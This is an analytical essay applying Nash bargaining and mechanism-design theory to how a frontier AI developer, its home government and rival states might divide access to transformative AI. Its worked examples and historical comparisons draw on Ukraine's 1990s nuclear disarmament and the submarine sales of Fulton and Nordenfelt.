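# How a private developer of transformative AI would bargain with rival states over access

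## The bargain: what the developer, its home state and rival states can each do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy or the military balance on the scale of an industrial revolution. Private companies are trying to build it, and the leading ones answer to the government of either the United States or China. Those two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most capable models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*) and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. A government elsewhere that wants the best models has to deal with a foreign firm and the government behind it. It might pay the firm, take what the firm has, or join other governments against the firm. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory about how parties divide a gain they can only make jointly, helps to work out which.

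In the simplest case, the players are one developer, its home state, and two foreign states, A and B, that are rivals of the home state and of each other. The home state has legal and police power over the developer's staff, offices and computers. All three governments want the technology, and each would prefer that the other two not have it. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments may even come to believe that a country that alone held very powerful AI would use it to destroy their own. That belief can shape policy even while it is deeply uncertain whether AI could make this possible.

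### What the firm has to sell

Access means whatever a state can obtain from the developer. The fullest form is a copy of the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A government with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the firm, alter it, strip out its safeguards and pass it on. Copying the file costs next to nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that cheap copying undermined American export limits on strong encryption in the 1990s. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the US government had dismantled most of the limits by 2000.

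Use over a network is a weaker form of access. The weights stay on computers the firm controls, the customer sends requests and gets answers, and the firm or its government can end access at any time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, to get a licence before supplying its most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

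*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a middle option in which chips enforce rules about their own use. A state would get private, irrevocable access to a model, and the developer would know that the state could not modify the model or pass it on. A developer can also sell early or exclusive access, or a promise to refuse a rival.

These forms of access leave the firm with very different amounts of leverage. Once it has handed over the weights, it has little left to withhold, whereas a state that buys a service depends on the firm's continued goodwill. Even a state with the weights still needs computing power, though. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if a model's abilities depend on heavy computation during use, stealing the weights saves only the cost of training, and running the model as widely as the leading models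 run would cost much more than training it.

### What each state can do

A state seeking access can offer concessions other than money, and it can make them to the developer's home government instead of the developer. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States, so the US government gained a concession in exchange for technology that American companies sell.

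Seizure is mainly a choice for the home state, since the firm's people and machines are within its reach. It is a form of expropriation, which means taking a firm's property or control of it, with or without compensation, and includes gradual taking through taxes, licences and orders. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of many controls. It expects Washington to start with compulsory reporting, then move to a say over who may use a model, then to classified work inside the firms, and to consider a takeover only if those fail or a crisis comes. It also gives a reason a government might hold back, arguing that a nationalised laboratory in China could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Seizure may therefore get a state much less than it could have bought.

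Foreign states have less direct means. They can form a buyers' bloc and agree on joint terms, or agree not to buy at all. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects competition over AI rules to push countries with similar interests into clubs, but expects their remaining differences to hinder those clubs. A buyers' bloc would have the same problem, and its members would also be tempted to buy alone.

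Any state can, in theory, build a rival system. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the standard size for frontier work in 2026, at three to five billion dollars before any model is trained on it, and the cost of the leading training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They judge that no state outside the two producers is credibly on course to develop frontier models independently. Waiting is cheaper. Better algorithms alone halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to match in 2026. A state that waits can always have last year's model, or an open-weight one that its developer has published for anyone to run, but it may not have the model its adversary is using.

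Rival states' remaining options are theft and sabotage. A state that can steal the AI doesn't need the developer's consent, while sabotage gives it no access and only keeps others from getting ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which states threaten to sabotage any AI project they find dangerous. This threat works only if each state can see what the others are building and can reliably disrupt a project before it yields a decisive advantage.

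### What the firm can do

The developer can sell to one state, to all of them or to none. It can also withdraw a service it has already sold, or try to relocate. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, count relocation, and even the threat of it, among the ways AI companies weaken governments. They write that governments can respond by restricting exports, blocking the supply of chips, and cutting a company off from the electricity grid or state-backed cloud computing.

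The option to move drew attention in mid-2026. Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, published by the Norwegian outlet Digi.no, reported that European politicians had written to the EU about offering Anthropic a "new home", and questioned how realistic the idea was. The doubt seems right to me, because an invitation would not provide chips, power stations or an export licence.

Withdrawing service is easier, but the developer would lose customer revenue that it cannot go long without. The leading laboratories borrow far ahead of their earnings, and Woodward and Rogoyski call them commercially fragile.

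### Splitting the gain

What a firm can charge depends on what each side would have without a deal, which can mean two different things. A party's disagreement payoff is what it receives if the two sides never agree. Its outside option is what it can get by leaving the negotiation and dealing elsewhere or not at all.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two equally skilled bargainers will settle on the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible, where each side measures its gain from its disagreement payoff. For a simple division of money this gives a rule that Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, states in ordinary words. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, and the surplus is whatever the deal adds to the two disagreement payoffs together:

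firm's share = firm's disagreement payoff + ½ × (value of the deal − both disagreement payoffs)

In an invented example, exclusive access is worth 100 to the home state and costs the firm nothing to provide. If the firm can sell abroad for 60 instead, its disagreement payoff is 60 and the home state's is 0. A deal adds 40, which they split equally, so the firm gets 80. If the home state bans foreign sales, both disagreement payoffs are 0 and the firm gets 50. If the state can also seize the technology and keep 40 of its value, its disagreement payoff rises to 40, the surplus falls to 60, and the firm gets 30. The state gains 20 from being able to seize the technology, even though it does not do so.

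The example leaves out the home state's fear of a foreign sale. Such a sale can create an externality, which is a gain or loss that one state's acquisition causes to a state that did not acquire. Suppose foreign sales are allowed and one would harm the home state by 20. The home state's disagreement payoff is then −20, the surplus is 60, and the firm gets 90 instead of 80. Part of that price is payment for not selling abroad, as was part of the price paid for Ukraine's inherited nuclear weapons.

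### When an outside option counts

Nash's rule describes an outcome but not how the parties reach it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) links the rule to a bargaining model in which two sides take turns making offers and want to settle, either because they value a later deal less or because the talks might collapse. As those pressures become very small, the outcome approaches Nash's. If delay is the only pressure, a firm that discounts the future three times as heavily as the state gets a quarter of the value, which would put a developer with debts to service at a disadvantage.

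In this model, an outside option sets a floor under a party's payoff and otherwise has no effect. *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) states this rule and traces it to the 1986 article. The firm that can sell abroad for 60 would get 50 without the foreign buyer. Because 60 is more than 50, the firm can credibly threaten to leave, and the home state has to match the 60. The home state has no reason to offer more, because the firm would get only 60 by leaving. If the foreign price were 40, the threat to leave would not be credible and the firm would still get 50.

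| Situation (invented numbers) | Firm's share if the alternative is a disagreement payoff | Firm's share if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| Firm can sell abroad for 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Home state bans foreign sales | 50 | 50 |
| Home state bans sales and can seize, keeping 40 | 30 | 50 |

In the last row, the power to seize has no effect under the outside-option rule, because the state would get 50 from an ordinary deal and only 40 from seizure.

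Wickelgren's test for which column applies is whether a party can enjoy the alternative while the talks go on. Someone selling a house can live in it while negotiating, so the benefit of living there is part of the disagreement payoff. Selling to another buyer ends the negotiation, so that buyer's offer is an outside option.

On this test, the price depends on the form of access. A firm that earns steady income from foreign subscribers while it talks to its home state is like the owner living in the house, and 80 is the better estimate. If its alternative is to hand the weights to a foreign state once and for all, the better estimate is 60. Similarly, the home state can lower the price through gradual pressure even where threatening an outright takeover would not. A single irreversible seizure belongs in the right-hand column, where a seizure worth 40 has no effect. But if the government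 can order the firm to serve it during the talks, while the firm earns nothing, the government already has its 40 and the firm's share drops to 30.

Real negotiations can fall between the cases in the columns, because a war or a change of government may end them whether or not anyone walks out. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a formula for this. What a party would receive after such a breakdown is weighted by the breakdown rate divided by the sum of that rate and the party's discount rate. If the two rates are equal, a foreign sale worth 60 after a breakdown counts as 30, and the firm gets 65.

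Some experimental evidence supports the outside-option rule. Wickelgren cites a 1989 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton with students at the London School of Economics, in which the rule predicted the bargains much better than adding the outside option to an equal split did. But the theory's predictions depend on the bargaining procedure. If a party can accompany an offer with a threat to leave immediately if the other side refuses, the model has several equilibria, and in some of them the ultimatum works. The 1989 survey also calls it "worrying" that Harsanyi and Selten, using a somewhat different model, reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

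### Where the foreign price comes from

Both columns take the 60 as given, but as Talamàs observes, an outside option is often the result of a bargain with somebody else. Suppose A and B each value access at 60 and the firm has no other customer. If only A is interested, an equal split gives the firm 30. If A and B bid against each other, the firm can get the full 60. In one of the models in the 1989 survey, where both buyers hear each price and can answer it, two buyers with equal values bid the price all the way up to that value.

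If A and B form a bloc and bid as one, the foreign price falls back to 30. The home state gains from this even though it isn't in the bloc, because the firm's share at home falls from 80 to 65 if foreign income is a disagreement payoff, and from 60 to 50 if it is an outside option.

How much the developer gets also depends on how it sells access. If the home state values access at 100 and a single foreign buyer values it at 60, open bidding gets the developer about 60. If it must instead negotiate with one buyer at a time, and can switch buyers only when it is its own turn to make an offer, it gets about 50, the same as if the foreign buyer did not exist. A developer that wants governments to compete therefore has to arrange for them to bid openly against each other.

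### Promises

All these figures assume that the parties keep their word. A commitment binds a party to a later action that it may then prefer not to take, and the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that such commitments are hard to make.

The developer struggles to make its promises credible because its product is so easy to copy. A state that pays 80 for exclusive access needs reason to believe that the firm will not sell the same file to a rival next week. The home state has the same problem because a government that pays the developer today can still resort to seizure later. So does any government that offers a foreign customer lasting service, as Woodward and Rogoyski illustrate with satellite navigation. Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe went on to fund its own system, Galileo, despite decades of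 alliance. Where no court can enforce a promise, the parties have to rely on a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps because it expects to lose more later by breaking it than it would gain now. Such agreements can fail, as happened with oil in Iran.

The risk of broken promises also helps explain why seizures happen. In the basic haggling model, both sides know everything relevant and agree at once, so the power to seize affects the price but nobody uses it. A seizure can happen when the two sides have different information about what the technology is worth or how much of it would survive a takeover. It can also happen when they agree on both points but can't make promises that the other side will believe.

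### Comparing the cases

No historical case matches this situation exactly. An oil company cannot take its wells abroad, and an arms inventor sells machines one at a time. Ukraine was a state, with an army and no government above it. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, comes close in some ways, but its hardware cannot be copied like a file. Its chip sales to China are also an example of common agency, in which several governments each try to influence the same firm.

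Four features make the cases comparable all the same, and each corresponds to a number in the example:

- Who can coerce the seller decides whether it faces the 80, the 50 or the 30.
- How fast rivals catch up decides how long access stays worth 100, and so how much a buyer gains by waiting.
- Whether the asset works without the firm decides how much of its value a state keeps after seizing it. The 40 would be close to 100 for an oil well that local engineers can run, and close to nothing for a model whose staff have left and whose computers are in another country.
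- Whether buyers can combine decides if the foreign price is 60 or 30.

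## Ukraine's inherited nuclear weapons, 1991–1996: payment for not selling

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, newly independent Ukraine had the world's third largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. The United States and Russia did not need more warheads, but both wanted these out of Ukraine. By June 1996 Ukraine had given them all up in exchange for money, reactor fuel, cancelled debts and promises. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) used the episode to ask how much a seller can earn when each buyer fears that another will get the goods. They found that the seller sometimes earns most by collecting payments from all the buyers without selling to any of them.

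### What Ukraine held and what it could use

Ukraine inherited 176 silo-based intercontinental missiles, which could carry 1,240 warheads, and 44 long-range bombers, according to *The Trilateral Process* (2011), a history the former American diplomat Steven Pifer wrote for the Brookings Institution. The warheads for the bombers' cruise missiles brought the strategic total to about 1,900, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine also had about 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads, but Russia had taken them all back by mid-1992.

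Ukraine possessed the strategic weapons without fully controlling them. Both governments said a missile launch required orders from both Russian rocket-force headquarters and the Ukrainian president. American officials thought Ukraine might be able to launch without the Russian order. In autumn 1993 they were surprised to learn that Ukrainian troops alone guarded the stored warheads, although the Russians had removed the firing devices.

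Keeping the arsenal would have been hard. Soon after independence, senior officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day going through the problems with foreign and defence ministry officials. The warheads had a service life of at most 10 to 15 years, which for many would end before 2000. Ukraine had no test site. The officials expected a Ukrainian nuclear infrastructure to cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government never mentioned this review in public, and Pifer suggests that it may have feared weakening its bargaining position. Ukraine's alternative to a deal was poor and getting worse, so its government had good reason to hide that.

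### What Washington and Moscow gave

Some American officials wanted Ukraine to keep nuclear weapons as protection against a resurgent Russia. James Baker, the secretary of state, wanted only one nuclear power in the former Soviet Union, and his view became policy. In May 1992 Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. After that the two sides argued mainly about terms.

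The argument lasted another twenty months. In September 1993 the Russian and Ukrainian presidents announced a deal at Massandra, in Crimea, but it collapsed almost at once. In November the Ukrainian parliament claimed ownership of the weapons and suggested that Ukraine had to give up only 42 per cent of the warheads. By then the United States, which had left most of the bargaining to Russia and Ukraine, had begun to mediate.

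Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send every warhead to Russia for dismantling, with Ukrainian observers present. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations to compensate for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling. It also gave Russia a $60 million advance on a separate uranium purchase so that work on the fuel could begin.

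Russia and Ukraine made the exchange in instalments, so neither had to trust the other with very much at a time. In the first ten months, Russia had to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine had to hand over at least 200 warheads.

The presidents put two more terms in private letters. Kravchuk promised to send the last warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to defend at home. Yeltsin promised compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads Ukraine had already sent to Russia. Moscow insisted on secrecy because other former Soviet republics had also given up tactical warheads and might ask for compensation.

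The security promises followed on 5 December 1994 in Budapest. In the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and would not use force or economic coercion against it. They also said they would seek UN Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression with nuclear weapons, and would consult if questions arose about the commitments, but none of them promised to defend Ukraine.

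American officials offered "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied the kind of commitment that the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that it meant only "assurance". In *NPT and East Europe*, a late-1994 report by the anti-nuclear information service WISE, Western diplomats said they could hardly give Ukraine what they had refused Poland and Hungary. They also worried about looking as if they had been "blackmailed by a nuclear threat".

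Jehiel and colleagues wrote soon after these events and relied partly on press reports. Pifer's later history confirms most of their American figures but not the Russian one.

| Payment | Jehiel and colleagues | Pifer |
|---|---|---|
| First US disarmament money | $175 million | $175 million, as a promised minimum |
| US aid in 1994 | $700 million, half of it for dismantling | $700 million for both purposes, as a plan in March 1994 |
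| Further US aid | $200 million, as an "extra present" | $200 million, as aid for the 1995 fiscal year |
| Russian debt relief | About $900 million | $400–520 million, for the uranium in the tactical warheads |
| Russian reactor fuel | Not mentioned | Fuel matching the uranium in the strategic warheads, less processing costs |

Adding up either column would be a mistake, because the $175 million was a minimum for a programme that also supplied part of the $700 million, so the two figures probably overlap. Much of the total was also not a reward for restraint, since the fuel and debt relief paid for uranium that Ukraine handed over, and the dismantling money covered a cost Ukraine would otherwise have borne. That leaves a few hundred million dollars of economic aid, the assurances, and normal relations with the West. Ukraine had wanted far more, and Jehiel and colleagues report that it demanded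 $3 billion.

### How to charge buyers who get nothing

The model has one seller, one object and several buyers. Buyer i values the object at v_i. If i acquires it, buyer j loses a_ij, which can differ for every pair of buyers. If nobody acquires it, nobody gains or loses. A buyer suffers the loss whether or not it takes part in the sale.

In the following invented example, three states want one object.

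| Acquirer | Its gain | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 9 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 12 | – | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | – |

The most A will pay depends on which state would otherwise get the object. If the alternative is B, A will pay up to 22, because it gains 10 from getting the object and avoids a loss of 12. If the alternative is C, A will pay only up to 15. In an ordinary auction, B would bid as high as 17 to beat A, so A would win and pay about 17. Fear of a rival winning would also drive up the price under OpenAI's 2017 plan to have countries bid against each other.

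The seller can do better than 17. It first announces a set of rules, and each state then decides whether to take part. The seller can't take money from a state that refuses, and can't force the object on it. The rules are:

1. If every state takes part, the seller keeps the object, and each state pays very slightly less than the worst loss that another state's acquisition could cause it.
2. If one state refuses, the seller sells to the rival that this state fears most.
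3. If several refuse, the seller sells to one of the others, at prices that still make each state slightly better off for having joined.

Suppose B and C have joined. If A refuses, B gets the object and A loses 12. If A joins, it pays just under 12 and nobody gets the object. Joining is slightly better for A, and the third rule makes joining better whatever the other states do. B pays 9 for the same reason, and C pays 5. The seller collects 12 + 9 + 5 = 26 and keeps the object.

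No other scheme earns more. A can always refuse, and the worst that can then happen to it is a loss of 12, so it will never accept terms that leave it worse off than that. If the seller does sell to A, A will pay its worst fear plus the 10 it gains, which makes 22. But B now suffers the loss of 9 that it would have paid to avoid, so it pays nothing, and C pays only 1. The total is 23. The sale adds A's gain of 10 to the seller's revenue and takes away the harm of 13 that A's acquisition does to the others. In general:

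maximum revenue = sum of every buyer's worst fear + the larger of 0 and the best value of (v_i − total harm that i's acquisition does to the others)

The bracket is −3 for A, −9 for B and −3 for C, so the seller should not sell. If A valued the object at 20 instead of 10, the bracket for A would be 7, and the seller would sell to A and collect 33.

Not selling is also the best outcome for the three states as a group, since any sale would do more harm than good. But they are still 26 poorer than if the object had never existed.

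### Would the seller carry out the threat?

The scheme requires the seller to commit to the threatened sales, although in the example it would carry out most of them willingly. Once A has refused, A's loss no longer reduces what the seller can collect, and the seller earns 12 by selling to B but only 9, from B and C, by keeping the object. The threat against C is less credible. If C refuses, the seller is supposed to sell to B for 17, but it could sell to A for 22, and C would lose only 4 from that sale. If C knows this, it will pay 4 instead of 5, and revenue will fall to 25.

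The loss is that small only if selling costs the seller nothing. Suppose sanctions would cost the seller 15 whichever state it sold to. If only one state were still willing to deal, it would pay at most 10, so the seller wouldn't sell. A state that refuses to deal then has nothing to fear from the last buyer. The same reasoning applies with two buyers left and then with three, so without a binding commitment the seller collects nothing. A government that can punish the seller heavily enough doesn't have to pay it not to sell.

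Resale weakens the seller's control further. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, review a model in which each owner can resell the object until a distant deadline and nobody can make binding promises about later sales. The same buyer ends up with the object no matter who owned it first, and that buyer may not be the best owner for the group. The outcome is guaranteed to be best for the group only if every party can veto every transfer.

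### Buyers who combine

The 26 comes entirely from fear, so the states can reduce it by removing the causes of that fear. Suppose a state can bind itself never to acquire the object, and everyone believes it. The payments in the example then change as follows.

| States that have renounced the object | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 5 | 26 |
| A | 12 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
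| B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| A and B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

If A and B both renounce, only C remains a threat, and revenue falls to 9. But a state that renounces alone saves nothing. If only A renounces, A still pays 12, and B saves 5. Renunciation is therefore worth offering only in exchange for another state's. C gives up nothing and pays nothing, which might tempt the others to wait for someone else to renounce first.

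The states could also form a buyers' bloc and refuse to deal. If all three refuse, nobody pays and nobody is harmed. But the seller can then offer A the object for slightly less than 10, which leaves A slightly better off while B loses 9 and C loses 4. Jehiel and colleagues show that without side payments, every joint refusal that would benefit its members breaks up because some of them gain by leaving.

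Side payments can change this. A gains at most 10 by buying, and its purchase would cost B and C a combined 13, so they can afford to pay A to stay loyal. According to Jehiel and colleagues, buyers who can pay each other can always find an agreement that beats the seller's scheme for all of them, unless one buyer values the object far more than everything else at stake. But a seller who expects a particular agreement can design an offer that tempts some members to leave it.

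Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, are more pessimistic about blocs. They look for an agreement that no group of members, with or without the seller, would want to leave, and in the example there isn't one. The seller would accept almost any price from a state that left the bloc, so staying has to be worth about 10 to A, 8 to B and 6 to C. The bloc would need 24 in total and has no income. A stable agreement is possible only if some buyer values the object at least twice as much as the total harm it would do, which for A means 26 or more, and even that is not always enough.

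A bloc with side payments can thus succeed if its members can bind themselves before the seller approaches them one by one. Otherwise, its success depends on the seller being slow or badly informed. Real blocs, such as those that oil states and oil companies formed between 1970 and 1973, had no court to enforce their agreements.

Even when buyers don't coordinate, each may want another to pay. *Strategic Nonparticipation* describes two firms that have no use for a patent but would both lose if a third firm bought it. In an ordinary auction, each would like the other to buy the patent and leave it unused, so at least one gains by staying away. In the scheme that earns the seller 26, neither can leave payment to the other, because the seller will make the harmful sale unless both pay.

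### When the seller knows less than the buyers

So far everyone has known every number in the table. In a second version of the 1996 model, each buyer alone knows how much it values the object and how much it would harm the others by acquiring it. The seller can learn about values, because a buyer that values the object more will accept a higher price. It can't learn about harm this way, because the harm falls on other buyers and doesn't affect what the acquirer will pay. The seller therefore has to rely on the average harm.

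Jehiel and colleagues consider a case with two buyers, in which each buyer's value for the object and the harm it would do are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A seller who knew these numbers would sell only if some buyer's value exceeded the harm that buyer would do. A seller who doesn't know them sells to the buyer with the higher value if that value is above 0.75. This seller could therefore sell to a buyer with a value of 0.8 that would do 0.95 of harm, but would not sell to a harmless buyer with a value of 0.7.

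The seller still profits from the buyers' fear, since each buyer pays at least 0.375 even if it has no chance of getting the object. The seller's average revenue is about 1.11. If the object did no harm to the other buyer, the seller would sell whenever a buyer valued it above 0.5. It sells less often here because buyers who get nothing pay a higher fee when they are less likely to be harmed.

Private information can also hurt a bloc, because its members need honest reports from one another to decide whether any of them should acquire the object. Caillaud and Jehiel studied this problem in 1998 for buyers who know only their own valuations. They found, according to Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey, that members may fail to share information efficiently even if they can make side payments, which solve the problem in the corresponding models without externalities. States that want to act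 together against a seller may therefore fail even when they can pay each other, because each has reasons to misreport what the technology is worth to it.

### How well the model fits Ukraine

Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, a set of lecture slides on the model, interprets the settlement as the two powers each paying the full value of avoiding their worst outcome so that Ukraine would sell to nobody. This doesn't fit well with what they feared. In the model, the seller threatens each buyer with a sale to the rival it fears most. Washington's main nuclear rival was Russia, but Washington wanted Russia to have the warheads, so Ukraine couldn't play the two against each other. They resembled A and B after both have renounced the object, when only a sale to a third buyer can threaten them, so 9 is a better comparison than 26.

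A sale was probably not the main fear, either. Jehiel and colleagues write that several countries, especially in the Middle East, wanted Ukrainian weapons or fissile material, but in Pifer's account Washington and Moscow worried mostly that Ukraine would keep the arsenal and become a nuclear state itself. In the model, an unsold object is harmless, whereas both powers thought it would be harmful for Ukraine to keep the weapons. They paid to have the weapons removed, which required more of Ukraine than a promise not to sell them.

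The assumption that nobody can coerce the seller also fails. Baker publicly implied that American aid depended on carrying out nuclear commitments. Ukraine owed Russia $1.5–2 billion for gas, and Russia sometimes reduced the supply, though it had to be careful because its gas exports to Europe went through Ukrainian pipelines. Some people in Kyiv believed Ukraine could not keep the weapons and remain independent. When Kravchuk had second thoughts two days before the signing, Clinton warned him of major damage to relations with the United States. The parliamentary opposition leader Ivan Zayetz said Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered to American and Russian pressure", as Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* reported in 1994.

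Ukraine's arsenal was also divisible, which helped it. With 1,900 warheads, Ukraine could hand over some, check that the fuel had arrived, and then hand over more. It could also make its restraint credible, as the model requires, because a dismantled warhead cannot be sold later. By 2001 Ukraine had also destroyed its last missile silo.

The model does explain why two powers with no use for the weapons paid at all, because they were paying to prevent a harm. The modest price is easier to explain by Ukraine's bargaining position, set out earlier. The arsenal was expensive to keep and losing value, and the other side could penalize Ukraine for refusing.

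### Payment in promises

Washington and Moscow delivered the fuel, debt relief and dismantling money while Ukraine still had warheads to withhold, which made that part of the settlement self-enforcing. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief nearly stopped the final shipments, but the two governments settled it before the last trains left on 31 May.

The security assurances had no such support. They were most valuable after the warheads were gone, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Ukrainian negotiators asked for a treaty, and the Americans refused. Baker had agreed to package assurances for Ukraine only if they repeated commitments the United States had already made. Ukraine nevertheless printed the memorandum in its collection of international treaties.

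According to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum during its 2003 dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island, or when Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The memorandum's clause on Security Council action covers only aggression in which nuclear weapons are used, and Russia has a veto in the Council.

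These events show that a seller should value a promise by what the other side will still want to do once the sale is complete. By that standard, the assurances were worth much less than their text suggests, and the most doubtful came from Russia, the state Ukraine had most reason to fear. Ukraine did get the economic aid and better relations with the West, and by the late 1990s it was among the largest recipients of American assistance. None of this proves that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. It might not have been able to maintain or launch them, and trying to keep them could have brought on a crisis with Russia much earlier.

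### If the object can be copied

A developer of transformative AI could in principle charge states for refusing to sell to their rivals. The example illustrates how copying would raise the price. Suppose that each copy of the weights is worth the same to its owner whoever else has one, and that the harms from rivals' copies add up. The developer can now threaten A with sales to both B and C, which would harm A by 17. The most harm it can threaten rises to 13 for B and 9 for C, so a developer that can commit itself collects 39 for selling to nobody, up from 26.

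But the 39 depends on a promise not to sell, which is hard to believe while the developer keeps the file. States that expect it to sell anyway won't pay it not to. The developer can then only sell three copies, for up to 10, 8 and 6, or 24 in all, and all three states are worse off than if none of them had the technology. A state paying for restraint would need some way to check that no copy had been sold, or would have to pay in instalments for as long as the developer refused to sell.

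The home state, unlike the buyers in the model, can ban foreign sales. If the punishment for breaking the ban is certain and severe, the developer can't credibly threaten to sell abroad, and the home state needn't pay it not to. Foreign states can't rely on the developer's refusal to sell to their rivals, since the home state may order it to sell.

A foreign state may also be harmed when the developer sells to nobody. If the foreign state fears the home state most, the worst harm may already be done once the model is on computers the home state can reach, and paying the developer not to sell to others wouldn't change that. The foreign state would have to pay for its own copy or for limits on how the home state uses the technology, and the developer can't promise those limits on its government's behalf.

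Finally, the model has only one seller, while several companies are developing frontier AI. A state that pays one of them to refuse a rival gains little if the rival can buy from another, and the payment gives every other developer a reason to ask for the same. Moscow hid its debt relief because it feared similar claims from other republics, and Baker had at first resisted security assurances for the same reason.

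## Arms inventors who sold to both sides: Fulton and Nordenfelt

Robert Fulton, the American engineer who later made the steamboat a commercial success, spent nine years trying to sell submarines and naval mines to France and Britain, which were at war for most of that time. Eighty years later, the Swedish arms maker Thorsten Nordenfelt sold one submarine to Greece and two to its rival, the Ottoman Empire, and built a fourth for Russia, another Ottoman rival. Unlike Ukraine, which could not add to its stock of warheads, Fulton and Nordenfelt could make more of what they sold, so any government that dealt with them had to consider who would get the next one.

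### Fulton's offer to France

The fullest record of the negotiations is Fulton's own papers, printed in *Robert Fulton and the Submarine* (Parsons, 1922), so it gives the seller's version of events. Fulton first wrote to the French government in December 1797. By October 1798 he was asking to be paid only if the weapon worked. He proposed that France pay him 500,000 francs when he destroyed a large British warship, to finance ten more submarines, and a further sum for every gun on the ships he sank or disabled.

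French officials worried that Britain would copy the submarine and use it against France. Fulton replied that France could blockade the Thames and force Britain to submit before the British understood the mechanism. By his argument, France needed to be the only owner just until Britain submitted.

Fulton eventually got permission to build a hand-powered submarine, the *Nautilus*, and dived in it with two companions in July 1800. The next year, at Brest, he destroyed a small ship with an underwater mine. But he refused to show his drawings to a committee of engineers, because the enemy might get hold of them and he regarded the invention as his property. He had also taken the leaking boat apart before Napoleon Bonaparte, then France's ruler, could see it. Bonaparte reportedly called Fulton a swindler and did not answer his last appeal. The Wright brothers would later face the same difficulty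 of proving an invention without giving it away.

### Getting him out of France

In June 1803 the British Admiralty secretly warned its commanders that Fulton's boat could endanger ships in the port of London. At about the same time, a British agent visited Fulton in Paris. Fulton told him that Britain had no interest in bringing such a boat into use. The agent conceded that Fulton might be right, but said ministers wanted him "out of France and in England".

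Fulton asked for £10,000 to leave France and £100,000 for the invention, which he valued as highly as one of the largest warships. The foreign secretary, Lord Hawkesbury, would not pay before a demonstration but promised to treat him generously. Fulton came anyway, in the spring of 1804. Parsons observes that ministers did not discuss a contract until they had him safely in London. By then the terms no longer included the £10,000, and the payment for the invention had fallen from £100,000 to £40,000.

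The prime minister, William Pitt, and the navy minister, Lord Melville, signed the contract in July 1804. It gave Fulton:

- £200 a month, up to £7,000 for equipment, and the use of the royal dockyards
- £40,000 once he had destroyed one decked enemy vessel, if commissioners agreed that the method would work against enemy fleets
- half the value of all ships his method destroyed while he directed it, and a quarter afterwards, for 14 years, with the £40,000 counting towards this
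- £40,000 for full possession of the method if the government did not carry out the plan, provided that commissioners found it practicable and better than existing weapons

Fulton had left his plans with a friend, who was to give them to the American government if Fulton died. He now promised to withdraw them and to keep the workings of his weapons secret for 14 years.

### The weapon or his silence

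The U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944) concludes from the last of those terms that Britain cared more about keeping the weapons from the French than about using them. *Robert Fulton's Submarine Struggles*, a post on the history blog Boston 1775, reaches a similar judgement. The contract supports this conclusion, since it offered the same £40,000 for a weapon the government put aside as for one that sank a ship.

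The British government seems to have bought Fulton's drifting mines, which he called torpedoes, in order to use them, but to have paid him to keep quiet about his submarine. In June 1804, before Pitt signed the contract, a commission of scientists and officers had reported that a submarine was possible but that nobody could use it to advantage, and the government never built one. Men in rowing boats, however, could carry the mines into Boulogne, where Napoleon's invasion fleet was sheltering beyond the reach of British warships. Ministers paid for more equipment after a disappointing first attack, and again a year later.

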